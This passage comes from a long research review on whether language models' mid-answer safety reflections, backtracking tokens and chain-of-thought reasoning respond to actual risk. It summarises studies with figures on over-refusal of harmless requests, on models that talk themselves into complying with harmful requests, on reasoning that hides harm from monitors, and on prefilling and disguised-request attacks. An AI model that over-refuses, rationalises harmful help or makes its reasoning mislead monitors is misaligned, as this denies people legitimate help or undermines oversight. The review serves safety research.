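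They also had a monitor judge whether something such as a hint had influenced the model's answer, using either the model's confession or its chain of thought. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession. These tests didn't fully suit confessions, which are meant to report broken instructions rather than influences.

None of this shows that the model bases its confession on its internal state. It can reread its answer, and usually its chain of thought, as an outside judge could. Barak and colleagues point out that the model also has access to the hidden states from when it wrote the answer. They suggest comparing its confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's, but had not yet done so when they published their results. If the model's confessions were no more accurate for its own answers, they would fail Nisbett and Wilson's test, which requires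 self-reports to be more accurate than an observer's.

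## How models are trained to check for harm in the middle of an answer

A model writes a confession only after finishing its answer, when the user may already have read something harmful. Several groups have therefore trained models to catch harm while they are still writing. Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If an attacker bypasses those words, for instance by writing the start of the answer for the model (a prefilling attack), the model tends to keep helping with the request.

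As with reasoning errors, whether the model's reflections track risk depends largely on whether training penalises false alarms as well as missed harm.

### Starting the answer again

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a special reset token in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. When a model writes this token, the software removes everything before it from the answer shown to the user. The model can still read the removed text as it writes the new answer.

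To build the training data, the researchers took prompts paired with one safe and one unsafe answer. They cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated the part before the cut as unsafe. They then fine-tuned the model to continue from that point with the reset token and the safe answer. They excluded the unsafe opening from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the model was not trained to write harmful text.

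After this stage, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful test prompts and Gemma-2-2B on only 2.4%. The researchers then used direct preference optimization with two kinds of text pair. In one, the better text was an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the worse text was the whole unsafe answer. In the other, the better text was an uninterrupted safe answer, and the worse text was a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer. Reset rates rose to 49.9% for Llama and 60.6% for Gemma.

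The second kind of pair only weakly discourages needless resets, because its worse text contains both a pointless reset and an unsafe answer, and a model can learn to avoid just the unsafe answer. No pair penalised a reset from one safe answer to another. Zhang and colleagues mention such pairs but left them out for simplicity.

Training with the token reduced the share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma, compared with training on the same data without it. Under a prefilling attack, Llama's share fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. An automated attack that produces long, elaborate prompts still succeeded 37% of the time.

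Llama reset on about half of the harmful prompts, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty, so many of the resets probably interrupted answers that would have been safe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such false positives, and in one of their examples the model resets just after refusing. Even in their example of a correct reset, the model has only declined to write a tutorial on fake news and suggested that the user try. The models virtually never reset on ordinary requests, so the token does separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, but it is much less clear that it can tell whether a partial answer is harmful.

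An operator can make this alarm go off less often by lowering the token's score before the model chooses each word. A small reduction removed most of the delay that resets caused and left safety about the same, which suggests that many resets were unnecessary. The largest reduction doubled the share of unsafe answers.

### Removing only the faulty part

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to repair only the faulty passage in an answer, rather than discard pages of good text because of one offensive sentence. The model writes a token that names the violated policy, copies the passage, and then writes a replacement. Each policy has its own token, so an operator can make the model stricter about racism, for example, without making it stricter about medical advice.

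The researchers had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers in which harmful sentences, each followed by a correction, appeared among harmless ones. The training taught the model to make the corrections but not to write the harmful sentences. The model also practiced answering without corrections on ordinary instructions and mathematics problems.

In a test on 100 answers that an attacker had steered towards harmful content partway through, the attack succeeded against Gemma 2 9B 52% of the time with ordinary training, 45% with a resetting method from another group, and 9% with BSAFE. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed. Every answer in the test contained the beginning of something harmful, so the test measures how often the model catches real harm but not how often it flags harmless answers by mistake.

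A successor method, which Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, avoids copying out the faulty passage. The model names the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove, and the software deletes that many from what the user sees. To create training data, the researchers inserted harmful passages into safe answers, so they knew exactly where the harm began and how the answer should continue. (The published formula leaves the harmful passage out of the text the model reads. Taken literally, this would teach it to backtrack from harmless text, but it is probably a slip in the notation.)

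These are planted errors, and small models trained on planted arithmetic errors were poor at catching their own. The method addresses this weakness with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Another language model, the critic, checks for violations, and the reward depends on the result.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not backtrack, and the answer is safe | 1 |
| Does not backtrack, and the answer contains a violation | −1 |
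| Backtracks from a violation and continues well | 1 |
| Backtracks from a violation and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracks from harmless text | −0.5 |

Under this reward, whether the model should backtrack depends on how likely the passage is to be harmful. Suppose that probability is p, the rest of the answer is safe, and any correction would succeed. Backtracking then earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, and carrying on earns (1 − p) − p, so backtracking is better only if p is above about 0.43. A model that always backtracked would earn 1.5 points less on each answer that was already safe than if it had carried on.

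The penalty works only if the critic recognises harmless text. The researchers tested the critic on 100 hand-written cases, and it was about 98% accurate. But they describe 43 of the cases as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low, so apparently all 100 contained a violation. If so, the test could not show how often the critic flags harmless text.

After training, attacks succeeded on 1% to 2% of harmful queries, compared with 24% to 28% for the original Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. When the researchers blocked the backtracking tokens in one model, that model's attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%. The backtracking therefore accounts for most of the improvement and is not performative. Sel and colleagues take unchanged scores on knowledge and mathematics tests as a sign that the model backtracks mainly when it should. But a model could delete a harmless sentence, write an equally good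 one and keep its score, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

### Asking the model every 32 tokens

A model might recognise harm in its own text without any such training. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) tests this with Progressive Self-Reflection. After every 32 tokens, the software adds a sentence prompting the model to label the text so far "harmless" or "harmful", then compares the probabilities of the two words. If "harmful" is more probable, the software returns to the last point that passed the check and has the model generate a new continuation. Otherwise, it removes the added sentence and lets the model continue.

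The researchers left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only a small separate network. This network uses the prompt, and optionally the first few tokens of the answer, to predict how many checks the answer will need. This prediction saves time on ordinary requests.

They also plotted the model's harm score, which is the probability of "harmful" divided by the combined probability of the two words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores clearly separated text written in response to harmful prompts from text written in response to ordinary tasks. Scores from the pretrained version of Llama, which lacked extensive safety training, also separated the two reasonably well. Phan and colleagues conclude that models can inherently judge whether their own text is harmful.

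The ordinary tasks included school mathematics and summaries of conversations, which differ from harmful requests in subject as well as risk. A score that rose whenever the text mentioned weapons or theft would produce a similar plot. The researchers also grouped the scores by prompt set rather than by whether each piece of text was harmful. A stricter comparison would use harmless answers about dangerous subjects, such as advice on storing medicines safely.

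On one set of harmful requests, checking once nevertheless cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of unsafe answers from 77.5% to 11.1%, and checking throughout cut it to 5.9%. The checks were much less effective against attacks that disguised the request as a language game, which still succeeded 46.2% of the time against Llama and 84.8% of the time against Qwen. Phan and colleagues point out that the method can catch only what the model recognises as harmful.

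The model judges whether its answer is harmful because it is prompted to, as Gemma was when it judged its trivia answers. The method shows that models have usable information about harm partway through an answer, but not that they would act on it unprompted.

### A reward for reflecting

*REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in two stages, to reflect without being prompted to. It mainly addresses indirect attacks, which hide a harmful request inside a puzzle or another task. The answer can then start out harmless and become harmful only after 20 tokens or more.

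The first stage was fine-tuning. The model answered an attack prompt, and the researchers cut the answer off after a randomly chosen step. GPT-5, acting as a teacher, then wrote a first-person reflection on what was wrong and what to do instead. Each reflection began with a special marker and was followed by a safe continuation, usually a refusal.

No classifier checked that the text before the cut was harmful, whereas the reset-token method used Llama Guard 2 for this. The instructions to GPT-5 stated that the partial answer was incorrect and asked it to explain the mistake in every step. If the cut came before anything harmful, the example would have taught the model to object to harmless text. A simple rule-based filter was meant to ensure that each example moved from a harmful opening to a safe ending, but the paper doesn't explain how the rules recognised harm.

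The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an answer earned 1 point if its final text was harmless and 0 if it was harmful. An answer that included a reflection gained a further 0.3 points (λ) if its final text was harmless and lost 0.3 if it was harmful.

| Final answer | With a reflection | Without a reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 + λ = 1.3 | 1 |
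| Harmful | −λ = −0.3 | 0 |

Let q₀ be the chance that an answer ends up harmless without a reflection, and q₁ the chance with one. The average gain from reflecting is then

(q₁ − q₀) + λ(2q₁ − 1)

If reflection raises the chance of a harmless answer to an attack from 0.1 to 0.9, it increases the reward by 0.8 + 0.24, or 1.04. On an ordinary request, where the answer is certain to be harmless either way, it increases the reward by λ, or 0.3. The increase is larger when reflection prevents harm, but reflection is still rewarded when there is no harm to prevent. A model that maximised this reward would therefore reflect on every ordinary request. If it reflected on every attack too, its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%, so its reflections would carry no information about risk.

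The details in the appendix do not remove this incentive. The researchers standardised the safety reward and the reflection reward separately within each group of eight answers. If all eight are harmless and only one contains a reflection, the safety rewards are equal and have no effect, while the answer with the reflection scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the average on the reflection reward. That reward has a weight of only 0.3, but the safety reward does not offset it. If all eight harmless answers contain a reflection, neither reward differs between them, so training does not push the model to stop adding reflections.

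The mix of prompts apparently did not teach the model when not to reflect. The fine-tuning data contained 1,500 attack prompts and 500 ordinary requests, but the researchers put every response into the same format, including the marker that opens a reflection, so the presence of a reflection did not indicate whether a request was harmful. In the second stage, the published instructions for the judge include rating both the text before the reflection and the final text, but the published reward formula does not use the rating of the earlier text. Giving the bonus only when that text was harmful would have discouraged false alarms.

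### What the REFLECTOR experiments measured

Training made the models much more resistant to attack. Under one type of indirect attack, Llama's share of harmless answers rose from 10.0% to 88.2% after fine-tuning and to 92.3% after reinforcement learning.

Ma and colleagues also varied the bonus. With λ at 0, the model gave harmless answers to 83.7% of these attacks, compared with 92.3% at 0.3 and 92.1% at 0.8. Raising λ above 0.3 also lowered scores on general tests. The comparison with 0 is doubtful because three of the five scores reported for that setting are identical to those of the model before reinforcement learning. The experiment also measures only whether a bonus improves safety, not whether it makes reflection more selective.

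In another test, the researchers prevented the model from writing the marker. The share of harmless answers fell only from 92.3% to 90.8%, which they interpret as evidence that the model has internalised the correction. The model may have reflected without the marker, as they suggest, or it may have refused without reflecting, in which case most of its reflections were not needed for the refusals that followed them. By contrast, blocking the special tokens in Sel and colleagues' backtracking method removed most of the protection.

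The paper reports the model's reflection rate only for harmful requests that it resisted. The rate rose from 85% when the prompt contained no harmful examples to 100% when it contained four or more. The model could have been responding to greater risk, but longer prompts or more familiar signs of an attack could have the same effect. With no harmful examples, the original model already resisted 76% of the requests, and the trained model resisted all of them. If both models faced the same requests, then for at least 61% of them the trained model reflected even though the original model had resisted without the training.

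None of the experiments gives a false-alarm rate on harmless requests. The evaluation includes 200 prompts from XSTest, a collection best known for detecting over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). But Ma and colleagues counted refusals as successes, so these were presumably XSTest's harmful prompts. The trained model's perfect score on them doesn't show whether it over-refuses.

The mathematics results give indirect evidence of how the training affects ordinary requests. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 84.5% to 90.2%, so the training did not make it refuse these problems. Its average solution grew from 228 tokens to 251 after fine-tuning, then shrank to 237 after reinforcement learning. The reflections in the paper's mathematics examples are longer than the overall increase of 9 tokens, so the model may reflect on only some problems, or reflect on all of them and write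 less elsewhere. The examples also show it checking fractions and discounts, so some of what it learned is general checking rather than attention to harm.

The formula and the training data both allow the model to reflect indiscriminately, and the published results don't show whether it does. To find out, researchers, ideally independent ones, would need to count how often it reflects on harmless requests.

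### Matching the amount of reasoning to the risk

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the amount of safety reasoning depend on the request. Their method puts this reasoning in a paragraph at the start of the chain of thought rather than in the middle of the answer, partly because a model that checks later may already have written something harmful in its reasoning.

They first observed that as attacks on Qwen3-1.7B became more complex, the model spent a smaller share of its reasoning on safety and more attacks succeeded. At each level of complexity, that share was also larger when the model refused than when it didn't. This does not show that the extra reasoning caused the refusals, since a model that is already about to refuse would probably write more about harm.

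A simple mathematical model supports their approach. In it, a prompt is the average of one harmful idea and k harmless ones. The harmful idea alone would produce a refusal signal of δ, but the harmless ideas dilute it to δ/(k + 1). Each statement about safety adds η(1 − δ)/(k + 1), where η is the strength of a statement. To bring the signal back up to δ, the number of statements, t, must satisfy

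t ≥ kδ / (η(1 − δ))

If δ and η are both 0.5, the model needs two statements for every harmless idea. The derivation assumes that each statement correctly identifies the harmful idea, so it leaves out the problem of detecting harm.

The reward has two parts. One gives 1 point for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and subtracts 1 point for doing the opposite. The other gives 1 point if the amount of safety reasoning suits the "risk level" of the request, 0 if there is too much or too little, and −1 if the paragraph strays from safety.

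In the judge's instructions, "risk level" mainly means complexity. A one-sentence request, safe or harmful, gets the lowest level and calls for two to four sentences of safety reasoning. A long or technical request gets the highest level and calls for more than eight. A short request for a bomb recipe should therefore get less safety reasoning than a long, harmless programming task. Wei and colleagues intend the model to examine complex requests carefully even when they seem harmless, which is a reasonable defence against disguised attacks. But the amount of reasoning is therefore not meant to track how harmful a request is. Only the other part of the reward, which scores the final response, depends on harmfulness.

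On a set of varied attacks, the full method cut the success rate against Qwen3-1.7B from 70.9% to 15.8%. The rate was 22.3% with only the reward for the final response and 34.4% with only the reward for the amount of reasoning, barely better than the 36.1% after fine-tuning. Matching the amount of reasoning to the request seems to help, but mainly when combined with the reward for the final response.

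Unlike Ma and colleagues, Wei and colleagues measured responses to XSTest's harmless prompts, which only look dangerous. The larger Qwen3-8B complied with 99.2% of them before training with the full method and 90.4% afterwards, while the success rate of attacks fell from 62.3% to 7.4%. With ordinary reinforcement learning on the final response, it complied with 95.2%, but 38.5% of attacks succeeded. The full method therefore made the model much safer, but the model refused or failed to help with about one in ten harmless requests.

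## Whether safety reflections respond to actual risk

Training can make a model refuse more attacks without making its reflections any better at recognising harm. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examined how much reasoning contributes to the decision to refuse or comply in four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B.

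The models answered 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The harmful prompts were mostly attacks that disguise what they ask for, and the harmless ones were mostly written to look suspicious. Four safety classifiers judged each final answer. When the researchers needed a yes-or-no label, they counted an answer as a refusal if at least three of the four classifiers agreed.

### Predicting the decision from the first token

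Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, and the paper's table gives 0.90 to 0.97 for harmful and harmless prompts combined. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, so it formed at about the time the model finished reading.

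A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. This is a weak baseline, because reasoning models tend to open with the same few words, such as "Okay". The hidden state at that point can contain information from the entire prompt, so a classifier trained on the prompt's text would be a stricter baseline.

A decision can also be predictable before anyone has made it. If an official reads every application carefully and always rejects those that ask for explosives, a colleague who sees only the applications could predict most of the outcomes, even though the official decides each case after reading it. Ri and colleagues say that an early signal is not a failure, since the right response to some prompts is obvious. The important question is whether the reasoning can still change the outcome.

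### What the rest of the reasoning adds

To find out, the researchers sampled eight chains of thought for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the continuation variance is

4q(1 − q)

averaged over the chains. It is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely (q = 0.5) and 0.19 when only one answer in twenty is a refusal (q = 0.05). In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further after that.

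Ri and colleagues compare these values with 0.875, the average that coin flips would give with eight answers. That baseline is easy to beat. Qwen3-8B complied with about 87% of the harmful prompts and refused 6% of the harmless ones. If it had decided each answer at random at those rates, its continuation variance would have been only about 0.29.

A low value doesn't prove that later reasoning has no effect, either. The method seems to have made the model answer directly from the shortened reasoning. If so, a model that always complied when cut off at 20% and always refused after its full reasoning would score zero at both points.

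The researchers compared answers with and without reasoning, sampling 32 answers to each prompt in both conditions and taking the majority decision to comply or refuse. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of the decisions stayed the same. Where reasoning changed them, it reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Counting smaller shifts gave similar results, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

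In signal detection terms, reasoning mostly shifted the decision criterion and did little to improve sensitivity (d'). In mathematics, by contrast, continued reasoning did reduce Qwen3-8B's errors.

### Changes of side

The study's most direct evidence on reflection comes from passages where the model's reasoning seems to reverse direction. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither way. The sample had four chains of thought for each of 500 prompts. Between 15% and 34% of the chains, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance at least once.

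For each change, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from the reasoning before it and 100 from the reasoning after it. In 71% to 92% of cases, the change was a performative reflection, meaning it had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

The other changes did have a significant effect, and 87% to 98% of them moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. The share of changes that had an effect varied by model. Qwen3-8B changed sides an average of 1.20 times per chain, but only an average of 0.10 changes per chain had a significant effect. GPT-OSS-20B changed sides just 0.32 times per chain, and 0.09 of these had an effect, so each of its changes was more than three times as likely to affect the answer.

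Some changes that appear to do nothing may have had small effects. With 100 answers in each group, an ordinary significance test would miss a shift of less than about 14 percentage points when refusals and compliance are evenly balanced. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since the three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences in a sample. And a change of side that has no effect is sometimes desirable, for example when a model considers an innocent reading of an obviously harmful request and rightly dismisses it.

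The researchers counted a change as "meaningful" if it moved the answers in the direction of the text, whether or not it moved them towards the right decision. A sentence that led the model to refuse a harmless request would therefore count as meaningful too.

### Prompts on which the reasoning decides

Averages over thousands of prompts can hide a minority on which reasoning matters a great deal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for such prompts in four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, they sampled five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers from different chains. The reasoning therefore helped predict whether the model would refuse, beyond what the prompt alone could predict.

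They then selected prompts on which different chains led to opposite outcomes, and studied 32 of them in each of two models. After each sentence of a chain, they had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed gradually over the whole chain. This test is better evidence about later reasoning than the continuation variance because it lets the model keep reasoning, but it covers only prompts chosen because the outcome depended on the reasoning.

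The DeepSeek model's early decisions do not look like judgements about risk. Given the same request for help with identity theft, the model almost always complied when its reasoning began as though it were working out the method for itself. When its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking for the method, it refused in all 15 runs. The risk was the same in both cases, but whether the model helped depended on a chance difference in wording.

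Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be part of the reason. The DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's chains of thought, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was trained to reason about safety rules and was rewarded for safe answers. This explanation would fit the results of training on copied chains of thought in mathematics. But the two models also differ in size, and a comparison of only two models can't establish the cause.

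Written reasoning can also help sustain a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that the same DeepSeek model was harder to steer away from refusing when its original reasoning stayed in the text.

### Risk and the appearance of risk

These findings don't show that the models fail to recognize harm. An early decision can still be a good one, and the refusal rates that Ri and colleagues report for separate sets of prompts suggest that it often is. Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, and refused 1.1% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Counting each refusal as an alarm gives a d' of about 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and between 3.0 and 3.6 for the other three models.

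On the harder prompts in the main study, the same calculation gives a d' of only 0.26 to 0.76. Those prompts are hard because the harmful ones look innocent and the harmless ones look dangerous. The models are evidently good at responding to visible signs of risk but much worse at judging the risk itself.

The hard prompts are also where deliberation should help most, because a person who paused over a suspicious request could ask what it would enable someone to do. In these four models, reasoning did not consistently improve results on those prompts. Written reflection therefore added little to a decision that was already sensitive to obvious risk. This resembles DeepSeek-R1's performative reasoning on easy factual questions.

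*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical models, supports the idea that models recognize risk early. It translated a model's internal activity into words while the model was still reading a request. A safety concern appeared at that stage in 11 of the 14 unsafe requests that the model later refused, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Refusal language mostly appeared later, as the model began to answer. In six other cases, the model showed the same concern but never formed a refusal, and it gave in. The sample is small, and because the requests were overtly unsafe, the study doesn't show how the model would handle a disguised one.

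### Recognising harm and complying anyway

Reasoning models can also write that a request is harmful and then comply with it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models trained to reason about mathematics or code. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of a set of plainly harmful requests, and the reasoning versions with 60% to 95%. In a substantial share of those cases, the model generated a justification for helping without anyone trying to trick it, for instance by assuming a good purpose that the user had never mentioned.

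In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already written that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. That figure is less impressive because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always said "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The written remarks are better evidence because the models made them without being asked.

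Yong and Bach then examined the hidden states of one of the models, s1.1-7B, and found one direction for how harmful a request seems and another for willingness to comply. As the model reasoned about the request, the harmfulness signal weakened and the compliance signal grew. Restoring the harmfulness signal partway through the reasoning could still bring back a refusal.

In the same analysis, the model's willingness to comply was already high at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, which suggests an early decision. Its arguments for complying may have weakened a real tendency to refuse, or they may have justified what it was going to do anyway. Either way, the model correctly noted that the request was harmful, and this did not prevent harm. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised refusals to over 95% on safety tests, so the model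 could be trained to act on its recognition of harm.

Other researchers have looked for where such models lose the link between recognition and refusal, with different results. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the refusal signal in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 dropped sharply at the first token of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned models the signal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped in the last few tokens before the answer. The two studies measured the signal differently, which may explain the disagreement. In both, the signal was still present after the model had read the prompt.

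### What a reader can learn from the text

People who monitor a model's reasoning face a problem if the model can write that a request is illegal and then help with it. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) measured how serious this problem is. The task was to predict from a harmful prompt and a complete chain of thought whether the final answer would be safe. The researchers compared people, language models and text classifiers with a simple probe on the hidden states.

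The main measure was F1, which combines the share of safe answers that a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are right. For s1.1-7B on one set of prompts, the probe scored 69 out of 100, GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 by reading the text, and guessing at the right overall rate scored 27. In a smaller test with 60 examples, computer science students and GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Interviews afterwards showed that they had in effect judged whether the text looked like deliberation, relying on features unrelated to safety, such as the length of the reasoning and transition words.

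The hidden states generally held more information about the outcome than the text did, but some comparisons were close. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had the best F1, but a text classifier had a higher area under the precision-recall curve, 61 against 54.

Chan and colleagues also tried to predict the answer early, with less success than Ri and colleagues. The F1 score was about 50 before the model had written any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common safe answers are and AUROC does not. But the steady rise suggests that the reasoning in these models either helped to settle the outcome or made it easier to predict. These models were trained to reason on mathematics and science problems, without further safety training, so their decisions may have been less settled before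 they started reasoning.

### Reminding a model to reflect

If reflections that change the outcome are rare, one remedy is to insert them. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, first sorted passages of reasoning by their role. Passages in which the model questioned whether a request was acceptable were common in responses that ended safely and almost absent from unsafe ones. They were also the passages most likely to lead directly to a safe response. This doesn't show that the questions caused the refusals, since the model may already have been inclined to refuse.

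Kim and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, was lower just before a question (1.30) than before other passages (1.47 on average). If the questions expressed doubt, one would expect higher entropy before them. The researchers think that low entropy marks a point where the model is settling on a course, and that a question can still change that course. A simpler possibility is that "Wait, let me think again" is a stock phrase that the model writes in predictable places.

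Their method, SafeRemind, inserts such a question when entropy falls below a threshold. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, refusals of harmful requests rose from 52% to 82% in one test, and refusals of XSTest's harmless requests rose from 4.4% to 19.2%. These rates give a d' of about 1.76 before the reminders and 1.79 after, while the criterion fell from about 0.83 to −0.02. The reminders made the model much more willing to refuse, but apparently no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

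It is also unclear what the timing contributes. When the researchers always inserted the question in the reasoning, the model refused 96% of the harmful requests and 31.6% of the harmless ones, a d' of about 2.2. The harmful set is small, so the difference from 1.79 could be chance, but there is no sign here that waiting for low entropy makes refusals more selective. The timed version did reduce accuracy in mathematics by less.

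### The defences on harder prompts

Ri and colleagues tested three defences that add text during reasoning, including SafeRemind and Progressive Self-Reflection, and six that retrain the model, including RAPO. None of the nine reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of the four models. The table shows three typical results. The d' values are calculated from the published rates, counting refusal of a harmful request as a hit and refusal of a harmless one as a false alarm.

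| Model and defence | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 86.9% → 34.7% | 6.0% → 35.0% | 0.43 → 0.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, SafeRemind | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafeRemind | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% | 0.36 → −0.10 |

The last row is the worst, because after the reminders Phi-4-Reasoning refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. The first two rows are better than the researchers suggest when they describe the defences as moving models along a trade-off. Over-refusal rose steeply in both cases, but d' rose too, so the models became more likely to refuse and also somewhat better at choosing what to refuse. These comparisons are only rough.

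Defences could also make a model refuse less. STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8%, but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%. Progressive Self-Reflection, despite its frequent checks, had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B.

The researchers had to adapt some of the defences, so their tests are not exact replications. Their version of SafeRemind always used the same sentence and allowed up to three reminders, whereas the original normally inserts one. They also applied Progressive Self-Reflection to the reasoning but not to the final answer.

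The three defences that add text mostly made reflection less effective. In nearly every case the models changed sides less often, and the changes that affected the answer usually became rarer too. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the number of changes fell by as much as 95%. A sentence about safety near the start seems to act like any other opening, with the model continuing in a similar way. *First Token Matters* supports this interpretation, since starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in one distilled model and from 49% to 20% in another.

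Some developers of defences accept that the safety decision comes early and try to improve it at that point. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains a model to recognise the risk before it starts to reason, on the grounds that reasoning suppresses the model's existing caution.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, take the opposite approach and try to make the reasoning affect the answer. They found that open models seldom explored harmful ideas in their reasoning and, when they did, seldom recovered before answering. They therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward for considering the harmful reading of a request and another for a safe final answer. It balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size. This is some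 evidence that performative reflection is a product of training and not a fixed limit of such models. A drawback of the method is that the reasoning itself becomes harmful, and someone may read it.

### Larger and newer models

The four main models in the study by Ri and colleagues have between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The researchers found the same early separation between refusals and compliance in Qwen3-32B but did not repeat the tests of whether switching between the two matters. Those tests require control over the model's reasoning, which companies do not give outsiders for their strongest models.

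*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 41,000 prompts each. Two language models rated the reasoning and the answers from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, such as preventing physical harm. In every model the reasoning was, on average, slightly more harmful than the answer. The largest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.028 points, partly because most scores were very low.

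The individual mismatches between reasoning and answer are more informative. Li and colleagues call it a leak when harmful reasoning comes before a safe answer, and an escape when the reasoning looks harmless but the answer is harmful. Leaks are a problem for anyone who displays or stores the reasoning, but in some of them reflection may have worked, with the model going through something dangerous and then turning back. Escapes are worse for monitoring because the reasoning contains nothing to catch. Most of the serious failures came from three small models. For the Claude and Gemini models, the judges could score only the reasoning that the companies make available, not the raw chain of thought.

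The companies' own reports give overall refusal rates, which do not separate the effect of reflection from that of a good early decision. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. So a strong model can keep both kinds of error low, at least on the company's tests. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found the familiar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

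Written reflections may also be harder to interpret in newer models. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning. A model with that ability could include or omit a passage expressing concern for reasons unrelated to its assessment of the request's risk.

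## How to test whether a safety reflection is sensitive to risk

Seven tests could help show whether a model is responding to harm or to text that merely looks harmful. Refusal rates and counts of sentences expressing worry don't distinguish the two. The first three tests require only a model that will continue a text someone else has started. The fourth requires thousands of continuations, the fifth requires access to hidden states, and the last two require training new models.

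| Test | Status for safety reflections | Closest existing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matched wording | Proposal | Matched right and wrong arithmetic steps in OLMo-3 |
| 2. Graded risk | Proposal | REFLECTOR's reflection rate as the prompt gained harmful examples |
| 3. Moving the harmful step | Proposal | Training data with harmful passages inserted at known places |
| 4. Removing or replacing the reflection | Partly run | Ri and colleagues sampled answers before and after each change of side |
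| 5. Reading and patching a harm signal | Partly run | Yong and Bach restored such a signal and refusals returned |
| 6. Unfamiliar kinds of harm | Proposal | Trained confidence tested on new subjects |
| 7. Randomly placed reflections | Proposal | Mathematics training sets with different shares of successful corrections |

### Same words, different harm

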